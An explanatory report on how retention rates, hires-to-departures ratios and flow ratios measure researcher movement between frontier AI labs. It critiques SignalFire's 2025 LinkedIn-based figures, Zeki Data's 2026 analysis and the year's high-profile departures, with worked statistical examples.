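# Researcher retention and talent flows between frontier AI labs

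## What do retention rates and talent-flow ratios measure?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. They compete for a few thousand researchers and engineers. Since 2025, several data firms have published figures on which labs keep their staff, which labs lose them, and to whom. The best-known figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used LinkedIn profiles and found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years.

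Few people have the experience to train a frontier model. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British company Zeki Data counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, and presumably considerably fewer have worked on a frontier model. Their work affects how quickly a lab's models improve and how easily the lab recruits others. Research programmes depend on trust and on knowledge that builds up inside a team, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out, so one departure can stall a project and unsettle the colleagues who stay. People who leave may also take some of that knowledge with them. Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, and alleges that OpenAI drew confidential information out of people it was considering hiring.

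Forecasters and investors can use staff moves as evidence of a lab's prospects. Labs disclose little about unreleased models, but a researcher's change of employer usually appears on a public profile. Researchers have seen unpublished results and often receive much of their pay in shares, so their decision to stay or leave partly reflects an informed judgment about the lab. Investors also draw conclusions from cruder staff data. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that its median employee had been there for about nine months, and argued that so many recent hires could put pressure on a company that presents itself as mission-driven. EconoTimes reported the estimate, which is not a company figure, in *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus*.

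SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) describes retention as both a leading indicator of whether a company will reach its goals and a lagging indicator of trust. Both could be true, but forecasting requires a leading indicator, and SignalFire offered no test of whether retention is one. Individual moves are even harder to interpret. When Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up she had co-founded, she said the role was taking a toll on her health. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI. A table of talent flows would show this as one move from a start-up to OpenAI, whatever the reason.

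### The four measures

Most published figures take one of four forms. The table lists each form with its formula and an invented example. A cohort is a group of people who joined in the same period, which the analyst follows over time.

| Measure | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year retention | members of a cohort still at the lab two years after joining ÷ everyone in the cohort | 200 people joined in 2023; 150 were still there on their second anniversary: 75% |
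| Attrition rate | departures in a year ÷ headcount | 100 people left a lab of 1,000: 10% |
| Hires-to-departures ratio | people who joined in a period ÷ people who left in it | 300 joined and 100 left: 3 |
| Flow ratio | moves from lab A to lab B ÷ moves from B to A | 16 went from A to B and 2 went from B to A: 8 |

If everyone were equally likely to leave in any year, either retention or attrition could be calculated from the other. A lab that lost 10% of each group every year would keep 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of a cohort for two years. CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, puts average turnover among UK workers at 34% a year for 2022–2023, counting both those who changed employer and those who stopped working. At a constant rate, that would leave about 44% of a cohort after two years, well below any of the figures SignalFire published for the labs. The conversion is only rough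 because new recruits are generally more likely to leave than long-serving staff, so two labs with the same attrition rate can have quite different two-year retention if one has a much larger share of newcomers.

An attrition rate depends on which headcount is used as the denominator, though the choice hardly matters for a company of stable size. If a lab grows steadily from 1,000 people to 2,500 in a year and 100 leave, the rate is 10% of the opening headcount but only 5.7% of the average headcount. Official statistics use employment across the year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note* gives the annual rate as the year's separations divided by the sum of the twelve monthly employment levels, which works out as an average monthly rate.

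Retention rates also depend on what counts as leaving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions* divide separations into quits, layoffs and discharges, and other separations, which include retirements, deaths and transfers to other locations. A public profile shows that a job ended but seldom why, so attrition rates from such data combine resignations with dismissals. A scientist who transfers from Google DeepMind to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Alphabet also owns, has left DeepMind but stayed with Alphabet. SignalFire noted that large companies can keep restless people by moving them within the corporate group. Whether those people count as retained depends on how the analyst defines the company.

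### How growth raises the hires-to-departures ratio

The hires-to-departures ratio is the easiest of the four to misread, because a lab can score well on it simply by growing.

Call the opening headcount N, the year's growth g and its attrition a, with g and a both as shares of N. Over the year aN people leave. To end up gN larger, the lab has to replace everyone who left and then add gN more, so it hires gN + aN people. Divide hires by departures and N cancels:

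hires ÷ departures = (g + a) ÷ a = 1 + g/a

Two labs that are equally good at keeping staff can have very different scores if they grow at different rates. If both lose 10% of their people in a year, one that grows by 10% scores 1 + 0.10/0.10 = 2, while one that grows by 150% scores 1 + 1.50/0.10 = 16. A lab with worse retention can even score higher. A lab that loses 30% a year while growing 150% scores 6, while a lab that loses 5% and grows 10% scores 3.

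Growth rates do differ that much. Zeki's estimates, reported by Nolan, put annual growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 at roughly 152% for Anthropic and 97% for OpenAI, compared with 27% for Google DeepMind. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*, SignalFire has acknowledged that nobody should expect Meta or Google to grow as fast as the young companies. Even so, SignalFire's August 2025 report, which multiplies the ratio by 100 so that 100 means no change in size, treats a high ratio as a signal of "both engineering demand and internal retention". The ratio cannot separate the two, but it reliably shows whether a workforce is growing or shrinking, since a ratio below 1 means that more people left than joined.

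If growth over the same period is known, rearranging the formula gives attrition as a = g ÷ (ratio − 1). A lab that doubles in size with a ratio of 5 must have lost 1 ÷ 4, or 25%, of its opening headcount. The growth figure and the ratio must cover the same people and the same year, and published figures often don't.

### Why a flow ratio depends on size

The flow ratio between two rival labs depends on their sizes as well as on which lab people prefer, because a bigger lab has more people who could leave.

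If 16 people moved from lab A to lab B and 2 moved from B to A, the raw ratio is 8. If A employs 3,000 people and B employs 1,000, then 0.53% of A's staff went to B and 0.2% of B's staff went to A. The ratio per head is about 2.7, which still favours B but is a third of the raw ratio. The wording of a published ratio can blur this distinction. SignalFire wrote that engineers were "8 times more likely" to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. That is a claim about each engineer's chances, and a count of moves would not support it unless the two labs had similar numbers of engineers. SignalFire reported an even more lopsided ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff made some of that movement predictable.

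The ratio also depends on how many people each lab hires. Suppose B hired 600 people in the year and A hired 300. If both labs had filled their openings with outsiders at random, the expected ratio of A-to-B moves to B-to-A moves would be 6, because A is three times as large and B had twice as many openings. The observed ratio of 8 is only a third higher. If B had hired 1,200 people, the expected ratio would be 12, and an observed 8 would suggest that A was the more attractive lab.

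That last adjustment, dividing out hiring volume, also removes some of the real effect. A lab that people want to join can hire 1,200 of them more easily, so its hiring volume is partly a result of the attraction the analyst hopes to measure. The raw ratio probably overstates B's attractiveness, and the fully adjusted ratio may understate it.

Small counts also make the ratio unstable. The denominator is the smaller of the two flows, which here is 2 people. One more person moving from B to A would cut the ratio from 8 to 5.3, and one fewer would double it to 16.

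### Old cohorts and different groups of staff

A two-year retention rate can only cover people who joined at least two years ago, so a figure published in May 2025 includes nobody who joined after May 2023. The researchers Meta recruited in the summer of 2025 will not have a full two-year rate until the summer of 2027. Statisticians can shorten the wait a little with a survival curve, which also uses the incomplete records of more recent hires, but its estimates for months 12 to 24 still have to come from people who joined more than a year ago.

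In a fast-growing lab, only a small minority of staff have been there long enough to count in a two-year retention rate. A workforce that grows 150% a year is 6.25 times its original size after two years, so the original staff would make up only 16% of it even if none had left. Kedrosky estimates that median tenure at Anthropic is nine months, which would mean that at least half the staff are more than a year short of counting in any two-year figure. SignalFire left the new AI labs out of its longer tenure statistics because they had too little history. Semafor also said, in *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because both have short histories and fairly small headcounts.

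The early cohorts were small. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in a single year, apparently 2023, while OpenAI grew from 375 to 770. In a cohort of 85, each departure lowers retention by 1.2 percentage points. SignalFire found a two-point retention gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which amounts to about two people in a cohort of 85 and six in a cohort of 300.

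The figures also cover different groups of employees. SignalFire's two-year retention rates are for all employees, its flow ratios are for engineers, and Zeki's figures are for research and advanced engineering staff, excluding managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff. A figure for one group can't be used for another. For example, if a lab of 1,000 people, 200 of them researchers, loses 100 people in a year, its attrition is 10%. If 40 of those who left were researchers, the lab lost 20% of its researchers and 7.5% of its other staff, so using the 10% figure for researchers would understate their attrition by half.

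Even the narrower categories are imprecise because they depend on job titles. Zeki counts "members of technical staff", a title that several labs give to both researchers and engineers. SignalFire's August 2025 report defines engineers by standard engineering titles and leaves out ambiguous ones, so the same person could be in one firm's count but not the other's.

### Vesting

Labs retain people partly through the way they pay them. Technology companies commonly grant new employees shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages, and anyone who leaves usually forfeits the unvested shares. Most schedules begin with a "cliff", a wait before the first shares vest. The wait is usually one year, after which the employee receives the first 25% (Walker, 2025, *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*). Companies impose the cliff to avoid giving stock to people who leave quickly or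 don't work out, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

Suppose a lab grants a recruit 48,000 shares over four years, with a one-year cliff and monthly vesting after that. Someone who resigns in month 11 gets no shares, but would own 12,000 a month later, so an employee who has decided by month 10 to leave has a strong reason to wait. Resignations are likely to be rare in the first year and cluster soon after it, so one-year retention probably overstates how well the lab keeps people. On the second anniversary, 24,000 shares are still unvested. If the share price has quadrupled since the grant, giving them up costs four times as much as it would have at the original price, unless the new employer makes up the loss. High two-year retention at a lab whose value is soaring may reflect these unvested shares as much as how people feel about working there.

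The vesting cliff now varies between labs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025), OpenAI cut its wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait altogether, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made a similar change between those dates. OpenAI's stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they had any shares (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). The change also gives a recruit who is unhappy after four months less reason to stay until the twelfth. The first people to join OpenAI under the new rule will reach their second anniversary around the end of 2027.

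## What did SignalFire find in 2025, and how far can LinkedIn data support it?

In May 2025, SignalFire put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Everyone counted in those figures joined before OpenAI began shortening its vesting cliff, so that change can't explain any of the gaps. SignalFire also found that engineer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic outnumbered moves the other way by 8 to 1, and that moves from DeepMind to Anthropic did so by nearly 11 to 1. It gave no cohort sizes or counts of moves.

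SignalFire, a venture firm that manages about $3 billion, took the figures from Beacon, its own database of more than 650 million people and 80 million organisations. It uses Beacon to spot promising people and to help the start-ups it backs with hiring.

SignalFire attributed Anthropic's lead to its culture, citing autonomy for researchers, open intellectual debate, flexible working, and careers that don't force people into management. It also suggested that engineers like to work on products they use, and that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was becoming a favourite among developers. These explanations are plausible, but SignalFire didn't test them, and a comparison of four companies could hardly separate the effect of culture from the effects of pay, growth or unvested shares.

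Two months later, SignalFire published *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025), written with Nick Lewis, who leads recruitment for Anthropic's commercial teams. This time the main explanation for retention was belief in the company's mission. Lewis knows Anthropic well but has an obvious interest in that answer. The article's other figures are acceptance rates for job offers, 88% for technical jobs and 95% for commercial ones, which don't measure retention.

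In August 2025 SignalFire tested one popular explanation for retention, that engineers stay longer at companies active in open-source software, and found no support for it. Among more than 20 technology companies, the most active in open source had slightly fewer long-serving engineers, with a correlation of −0.27. With so few companies, a correlation that weak could easily be chance.

### Who was in the cohort

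SignalFire took people "hired at least 2 years ago" and checked whether they were still with the same employer at the end of their second year, so its retention rate excludes anyone hired more recently. Some press reports applied the rate to those recent hires instead. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, gave Anthropic an 80% retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years", and Fortune (2025) repeated that wording in August.

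The changed wording would produce quite different numbers. Suppose a company hires at an even pace for two years, and its people leave at a constant rate that would keep 64% of them for two years, as at Meta. The average recruit has been there for only one year, so the share still employed is much higher:

(1 − 0.64) ÷ −ln(0.64) = 0.36 ÷ 0.446 = 81%

On Fortune's definition, then, Meta would score about as well as Anthropic did on SignalFire's. Anthropic itself would score about 90%.

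*AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* (Jackson, 2025) described the cohort as people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023. That is about right for Anthropic, which was founded in 2021. The other three companies are older, and SignalFire gave no starting date for their cohorts. Its method note gives only the period studied, 2023–2024. SignalFire may have counted only people whose second anniversary fell in those years, or everyone who had ever joined. If it counted everyone, DeepMind's 78% would include people who joined a decade earlier, when far fewer rivals were trying to hire them.

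SignalFire left out xAI and the Chinese lab DeepSeek because neither had operated for the whole of 2023–2024.

### Meta's layoffs and the Google Brain merger

SignalFire could only measure labs with their own LinkedIn company page. Meta's AI division has none, so the 64% covers all of Meta, including sales and support staff, and isn't an estimate for its researchers. Jackson reported that only 3 of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper introducing Llama, Meta's AI model, still worked at Meta in August 2025. That figure isn't an estimate for Meta's researchers in general either, because people named on a famous paper get more offers than most.

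Layoffs also lowered Meta's figure. The company laid off about 11,000 people, or 13% of its staff, in November 2022, and about 10,000 more in 2023. Together the two rounds removed about a quarter of the workforce. Anyone who joined between roughly spring 2021 and November 2022 faced both rounds within their first two years.

If the whole cohort faced both rounds of Meta's layoffs, and the layoffs fell evenly, about 75% would have survived them. Meta's retention apart from layoffs would then be 0.64 ÷ 0.75, or 85%, which is higher than Anthropic's. If only half the cohort faced them, it would be 0.64 ÷ 0.875, or 73%. The right figure depends on the cohort's start date, which is missing, and on whether Meta cut newer staff more heavily. Either way, the 64% is poor evidence that people at Meta were keener to leave. OpenAI had no layoffs on that scale, so its 67% reflects resignations much more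 than Meta's 64% does. SignalFire's remark that OpenAI was on a par with Meta therefore probably makes OpenAI look better than it should.

DeepMind's figure has a different problem. In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, its in-house AI research team, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Former Brain staff could record this in several ways:

- Someone who added a job at Google DeepMind starting in April 2023 would look like a new recruit, even after eight years at Google. Long-serving people are less likely to leave, so this would raise DeepMind's retention if SignalFire's cohort ran that late.
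- Someone who went on listing Google as their employer would be missing from DeepMind's cohort. If they later moved to Anthropic, the move would count as a departure from Google, and the 11-to-1 ratio would be too low.

People who already worked at DeepMind could cause an error in the other direction. If they closed their "DeepMind" entry and opened one for "Google DeepMind", they would seem to have left, unless the analyst treated both names as one employer. *Linked Employer–Employee Data from XING and the Mannheim Enterprise Panel* (Breithaupt, Hottenrott and colleagues, 2024) deals with a similar problem on XING, a German networking site where subsidiaries and even single offices can have their own pages. It uses a business register to group related employers. SignalFire didn't explain how it handled the merger, so the net error could be in either direction.

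### Could the gaps be due to chance?

Even if two labs were equally good at keeping people, their retention rates would differ a little by luck, and the smaller the cohorts, the larger the likely difference. For retention rates p₁ and p₂ and cohorts of n₁ and n₂ people, the standard error of the gap is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

and a gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be chance.

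SignalFire published no cohort sizes, so the calculation below is only an illustration. It uses Pasricha's headcounts from The Information, 85 for Anthropic and 375 for OpenAI. These almost certainly date from early 2023, because the same article gives a later figure of 770 for OpenAI, which was its headcount in November 2023. The figure of 1,000 for DeepMind is a guess, but a larger number would barely change the result.

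| Comparison | Assumed cohorts | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and DeepMind | 85 and 1,000 | 2 | 4.5 | −7 to 11 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 85 and 375 | 13 | 5.0 | 3 to 23 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, half-sized cohorts | 43 and 188 | 13 | 7.0 | −1 to 27 |

The 2-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is well within chance variation. To distinguish a gap that small from chance, each cohort would need about 3,200 people, more than ten times Anthropic's entire staff in late 2023. The figures therefore give no good reason to rank Anthropic above DeepMind.

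The gap with OpenAI is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The formula assumes that people decide independently whether to leave, but colleagues often leave together. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had hired 20 people from OpenAI before she announced her start-up in February 2025, according to Nolan. Twenty departures would lower the retention rate of a 375-person cohort by more than 5 points. If people typically decided in groups of three, the standard error would rise from 5.0 to 8.6 points, and a 13-point gap could be due to chance.

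The flow ratios are harder to judge without counts. If the 8-to-1 ratio came from 8 moves one way and 1 the other, its 95% range would be from just over 1 to more than 300. With 40 moves and 5, the range would be about 3 to 26. In both cases the moves favour Anthropic before adjusting for lab size, but the figure of 8 is very imprecise.

### Errors in LinkedIn profiles

SignalFire took its retention figures from public profiles that people write themselves, and warned that some would contain mistakes or incomplete dates. A job listed only as "2022–2024", for example, could have lasted anywhere from 13 to 35 months.

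Many people are slow to update their profiles after leaving a job. Until they do, they still count as employees there, which makes retention look too high. The delay is a particular problem after layoffs, according to *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data compiled from such profiles. Data firms add further delay because they copy each profile only from time to time. *Time Travel on Professional Profiles* (Bloom, Moore and colleagues, 2026) found a median gap of 58 days between copies in Revelio's data.

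A few months' delay in updating a profile hardly affects the record of someone who left in 2023, but it can hide the latest moves. In August 2025 Jackson named two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta without changing their public profiles. Non-compete clauses that keep departing DeepMind researchers on the payroll may lengthen the delay. Revelio tries to correct for late updates by comparing old copies of its data with newer ones and estimating how many departures have yet to appear, but SignalFire described no such correction.

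Missing or outdated profiles can make retention look too low or too high. People tend to polish their profiles when they are looking for work. Bloom and colleagues found that workers were 64% more likely to change employers around the time they revised an old job entry. Settled employees have less reason to keep a profile. Suppose 80 people in a cohort of 100 stay, and that 75% of the stayers and 90% of the leavers have profiles. An analyst would see 60 stayers and 18 leavers and calculate retention of 77%, when the true rate is 80%. But Revelio noted that people are less likely to record a departure into unemployment, retirement or caring for a relative, which makes retention look too high.

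Some people hide their employer, for instance because they have joined an unannounced start-up. If they give an end date for their old job, the retention figure is still correct, but the analyst can't tell where they went. If they still list the old job as current, the figure is too high. Current staff who don't name their lab are missing from the cohort, which biases the figure only if they are more or less likely to leave than their colleagues.

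Vague job titles can distort the flow ratios for engineers, though not retention for all staff. SignalFire left out ambiguous titles in August. If it did the same in May and classified people by the job they were leaving, it would have counted a "software engineer" who left DeepMind for Anthropic but perhaps not a "member of technical staff" who left Anthropic for DeepMind. That would exaggerate Anthropic's advantage over DeepMind. The effect on the OpenAI ratio should be smaller because OpenAI also uses the title "member of technical staff".

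People also edit past jobs on their profiles. Among US LinkedIn users with at least 100 connections, Bloom and colleagues found that 19.7% had changed the title or description of a job at least 60 days after leaving it. In technology, nearly one in three had. Someone who used 2026 profiles to count jobs that mentioned AI in 2022 would overcount them by about 30%. They didn't examine changes to employment dates, which matter more for retention.

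### Checks against official statistics

Nobody outside the labs can check these retention figures directly. US public companies must report their headcount but not their staff turnover (Dey, Haslag and colleagues, 2025, *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover*). OpenAI and Anthropic were private in 2025 and didn't have to publish either. Researchers have instead compared profile data with official figures for whole industries or the whole economy.

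Dey and colleagues used 8.6 million career histories, mostly from online profiles, to calculate departure rates at public companies from 2001 to 2016. Their rates correlated strongly with official rates across industries and over time. Revelio compared its monthly changes in US employment with those in the official survey of employers. It reported a correlation of 0.74 in one part of its document and 0.80 in another.

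However, Revelio's hiring and attrition rates were consistently lower than the official ones, partly because the official survey includes seasonal jobs and transfers between a company's sites. Revelio attributes another part of the difference to departures that people never record. Profile data therefore seem better for tracking changes over time than for measuring how many people leave. SignalFire used them to measure departures, and at single companies rather than across industries. An undercount of departures would not change the ranking if it were equally large at every lab.

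Breithaupt and colleagues checked 9 million job changes on XING and found the patterns plausible, because most people stayed in their field and moved to jobs at the same level or higher. But XING's users were not representative of German employees, and the researchers could confidently match only about 47% of job entries to a registered company. AI labs should be easier to cover, because profile data are especially complete for information technology in North America and Europe, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026). However, the paper also reports that these data favour large, established firms, and Anthropic was not one in 2023.

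SignalFire responded to such doubts in its August report by saying that large samples and long-term patterns help even out individual mistakes. That works for random errors, such as a start date that is a month too early for one person and a month too late for another. It doesn't work when people are late to update their profiles after leaving a job, because those delays all make retention look higher. Beacon's coverage of 650 million people also doesn't help much if only a hundred or so of them are in Anthropic's cohort.

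### What SignalFire has published since

The August report left the new labs out of its tenure comparisons, but it found that just over 52% of engineers at established technology companies stayed for four years. If they left at a constant rate, 72% would have stayed for two years, or fewer if newcomers are the most likely to leave. The two-year retention rates at Anthropic (80%) and DeepMind (78%) are higher than that, while OpenAI's 67% looks fairly ordinary. The comparison is loose because the labs' figures cover all staff, not just engineers.

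The text of SignalFire's next annual report, published in June 2026, contains no retention figures for individual labs (SignalFire, 2026). SignalFire added xAI to the labs it covered but still couldn't separate Meta's AI division from the rest of Meta. It analyzed the kinds of staff the labs employ and found that 9.2% worked in human resources and recruiting, 5.1% in finance and 2.3% in legal roles, all higher shares than at the big technology companies.

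That mix would affect any future update of the 80% figure. At twelve large technology companies, including Alphabet and Meta, SignalFire put annual attrition at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff. If the labs are similar, a lab that increases its share of sales staff will have lower overall retention even if it keeps its researchers as well as before.

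## How has movement between the labs changed since 2025?

Zeki Data's August 2026 analysis of 20,900 research and advanced engineering staff provides the most detailed evidence since SignalFire's. Zeki used public information to measure hires and departures, not retention. Nolan notes that the method may miss some people in these roles.

### Google DeepMind's losses

In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind hired about 12 of these specialists for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, the ratio had fallen to about two to one. DeepMind was still growing, but more people may have been leaving, hiring may have slowed, or both.

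The formula 1 + g/a allows a wide range of growth and attrition rates. If DeepMind had grown throughout at its average rate of 27% a year, attrition must have risen from about 2.5% to 27%, which would be an exodus. If attrition had stayed at 5%, growth must have fallen from 55% to 5%, and researchers would have been no more likely to leave than before. The actual rates probably lie between these two cases.

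The starting figure is also suspect, because the Google Brain merger happened in the first month of that quarter and may have made existing Google staff look like recruits. If half the apparent hires came from Brain, the real ratio was 6. The final figure may have a smaller error. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* reports that Google folded some DeepMind teams back into the parent company in August 2026, and those people could look like leavers. But few of them can have changed their profiles before Zeki compiled its data that month.

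Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. These shares can't be used to update SignalFire's 11-to-1 ratio of moves between DeepMind and Anthropic, because they cover only departures from DeepMind. They also partly reflect how many jobs each lab had to fill, and Anthropic was growing fastest.

In 2022–23, DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, and Zeki recorded no steeper fall for a major lab in any region. Anthropic and the French lab Mistral AI gained most from it. But a falling share of a growing market exaggerates the fall in actual hiring. Zeki found that research and engineering hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year. If total hiring in the region grew at the same rate, it rose by 86%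 over the three years, and DeepMind's own hiring there fell by about 29%, compared with a 62% fall in its share.

Zeki also compared the specialisms of people who joined and left DeepMind over twelve months. Specialists in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text, made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. This is a loss of share, although Zeki called it a net loss. With two joiners for every leaver, DeepMind would lose about 19 of these specialists in 100 departures and gain about 31 in 200 arrivals. Their number would fall only if DeepMind had fewer than about 1.2 joiners per leaver. Computer vision also lost share, while robotics and machine learning for science gained it.

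### Why Zeki's ratios are so much higher than SignalFire's

SignalFire published ratios of hires to departures for engineers a year before Zeki's analysis. OODA Loop reported the exact figures, and Semafor confirmed that they covered a single year.

| Lab | SignalFire: engineers, year to mid-2025 | Zeki: research and advanced engineering staff, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 |
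| Meta | 2.07 | 3 |
| Google | 1.17 (all of Google) | about 2 (DeepMind only, third quarter of 2026) |

Both firms put the labs in the same order, but Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is eight times SignalFire's. Growth and attrition would have to fit together if the ratios were right, and that gives a way to test them. With Zeki's growth rates, a = g ÷ (ratio − 1) gives these annual departures as a share of opening headcount:

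Anthropic: 1.52 ÷ (22 − 1) = 7%

OpenAI: 0.97 ÷ (5.7 − 1) = 21%

These estimates are rough because they combine average growth rates since 2022 with ratios for 2025. The result would be 5% if Anthropic's research staff grew by 100% in 2025, and nearly 10% if it grew by 200%.

Average headcount is a fairer basis for comparing these results with two-year retention, since some of the people who leave a fast-growing lab also joined it that year. On that basis, about 4% left Anthropic and 14% left OpenAI. If people kept leaving at those rates, 92% of a cohort would still be at Anthropic after two years (e^(−2 × 0.04)) and 76% at OpenAI (e^(−2 × 0.14)). Zeki's figures therefore imply higher retention than the 80% and 67% SignalFire found, but they cover different staff in a later period, and the gap between the two labs is similar.

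SignalFire's own figures are harder to reconcile with each other. A lab that doubled in a year while making 2.68 hires per departure would have lost 60% of its opening headcount (1 ÷ 1.68), or 40% of its average headcount. At that rate, only about 45% of a cohort would stay two years. Two-year retention of 80% implies that about 11% leave each year, and at that rate a lab would make 2.68 hires per departure only if it grew by about 19%. Anthropic almost certainly grew much faster. Recent recruits may leave sooner than the early employees SignalFire followed, but to explain the gap they would have to leave at more than three times the rate.

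Job titles may explain much of the difference. SignalFire may have left out "members of technical staff", whom Zeki included, and so have counted only a minority of Anthropic's engineers. It might even have counted people as leaving when their title changed from "software engineer" to "member of technical staff", though it didn't explain how it treated such changes. The table fits this explanation. Zeki's ratio is 8 times SignalFire's at Anthropic and 2.6 times at OpenAI, but only 1.4 times at Meta, where ordinary engineering titles are more common.

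SignalFire's report defines the ratio as engineers hired for each one who leaves, but its summary refers to labs "growing" their teams two to three times faster than they lose people, which adds some doubt about the definition. If 2.68 were net growth divided by departures, the hires-to-departures ratio would be 3.68, still far below 22.

The periods overlap by only about half a year, and SignalFire's figure for Google covers the whole company, most of which doesn't work on frontier models. Neither point explains the gap at Anthropic, and late profile updates probably don't either. Someone who moves between labs usually records the end of the old job and the start of the new one at the same time, so a late update leaves out the hire as well as the departure.

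Zeki's ratios are the better guide to how many researchers the labs gain and lose. The 2.68 figure for Anthropic is evidence of little more than how the labs rank.

### Following the authors of a paper

Tracking the people named on a paper avoids the problem of job titles, because the list fixes the group in advance and anyone can check where each person works now. Zeki checked the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and found that 13 of its 29 authors had left DeepMind.

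The paper came out in 2021, so 55% of its authors were still there after five years. At a constant rate, about 11% would have left each year and 79% would have stayed for two years, close to SignalFire's 78% for all DeepMind staff. The group is so small that the match is probably luck. Meta's first Llama paper lost its authors much faster. By Jackson's count, 3 of 14 remained after two and a half years, equivalent to losing 46% a year.

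Author lists over-represent senior and well-known researchers and people who joined early enough to work on a successful project. They leave out recent recruits and many of the engineers who keep training runs going. Labs that publish less will produce fewer lists to follow, and the projects they don't publish are likely to be the most commercially valuable.

Co-authors may also leave together. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold work, announced in June 2026 that he was going to Anthropic, and his colleagues Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel followed soon after. If Zeki's count of 13 includes all three, it was 10 before that summer.

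The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, studied all 356 people listed as authors on seven papers from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, up from 223 on the first five papers a year earlier. The longer list gives much better coverage of the lab's staff, but adding people from new papers changes the group, so a retention study would have to follow the original 223 separately.

### The main moves of 2026

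The year's best-known moves involved people who had already changed labs at least once, as well as some of Google's longest-serving researchers. The dates below are when each move was announced or first reported.

| Date | Who | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI |
| 17 June | Noam Shazeer | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
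| 19 June | John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
| 5 August | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le | Google DeepMind | Discovery Loop, their own start-up |
| 24 August | Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta |
| 26 August | Barret Zoph | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| 5 November | Cat Wu | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Thinking Machines Lab, Mira Murati's start-up, raised about $2 billion in July 2025. Co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta later that year, and two more co-founders were among the three who returned to OpenAI in January. At least two other researchers left the same week. The circumstances of Zoph's exit are disputed. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), Murati reportedly told staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told OpenAI's staff that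 Murati fired Zoph two days after hearing that he might leave, and that OpenAI didn't share the concerns about his conduct.

A former OpenAI researcher in touch with people at Thinking Machines told Kahn and Goldman that the departures were mostly about money. Shares in a young start-up are riskier pay than cash or shares in an established lab. The researcher also mentioned frustration over Thinking Machines' product plans, but said the company had since resolved it. Kahn and Goldman suggest that limited access to computing power may also have contributed. The evidence is thin because the account of people's motives comes from one anonymous person outside the company.

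Two of OpenAI's three January recruits soon left. Zoph was leaving again by June, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, and in August he joined DeepMind as vice president of research, a title reported in Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026). Metz went to Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Axios' *Anthropic job candidates face blunt money question* (2026). Yearly comparisons of employee profiles can miss such short stays. Profiles from December 2025 and December 2026 would show Zoph moving from Thinking Machines to DeepMind, but not his time at OpenAI in between.

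Shazeer and Jumper made more straightforward moves between rivals. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and helped lead Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring him and part of his start-up's team back. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold and had spent nearly nine years at DeepMind, according to *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A source told Business Insider (2026) that he had a year of garden leave, during which he would stay on the payroll but couldn't start work for a rival. Anthropic may therefore not gain his work until mid-2027, although DeepMind lost it in 2026.

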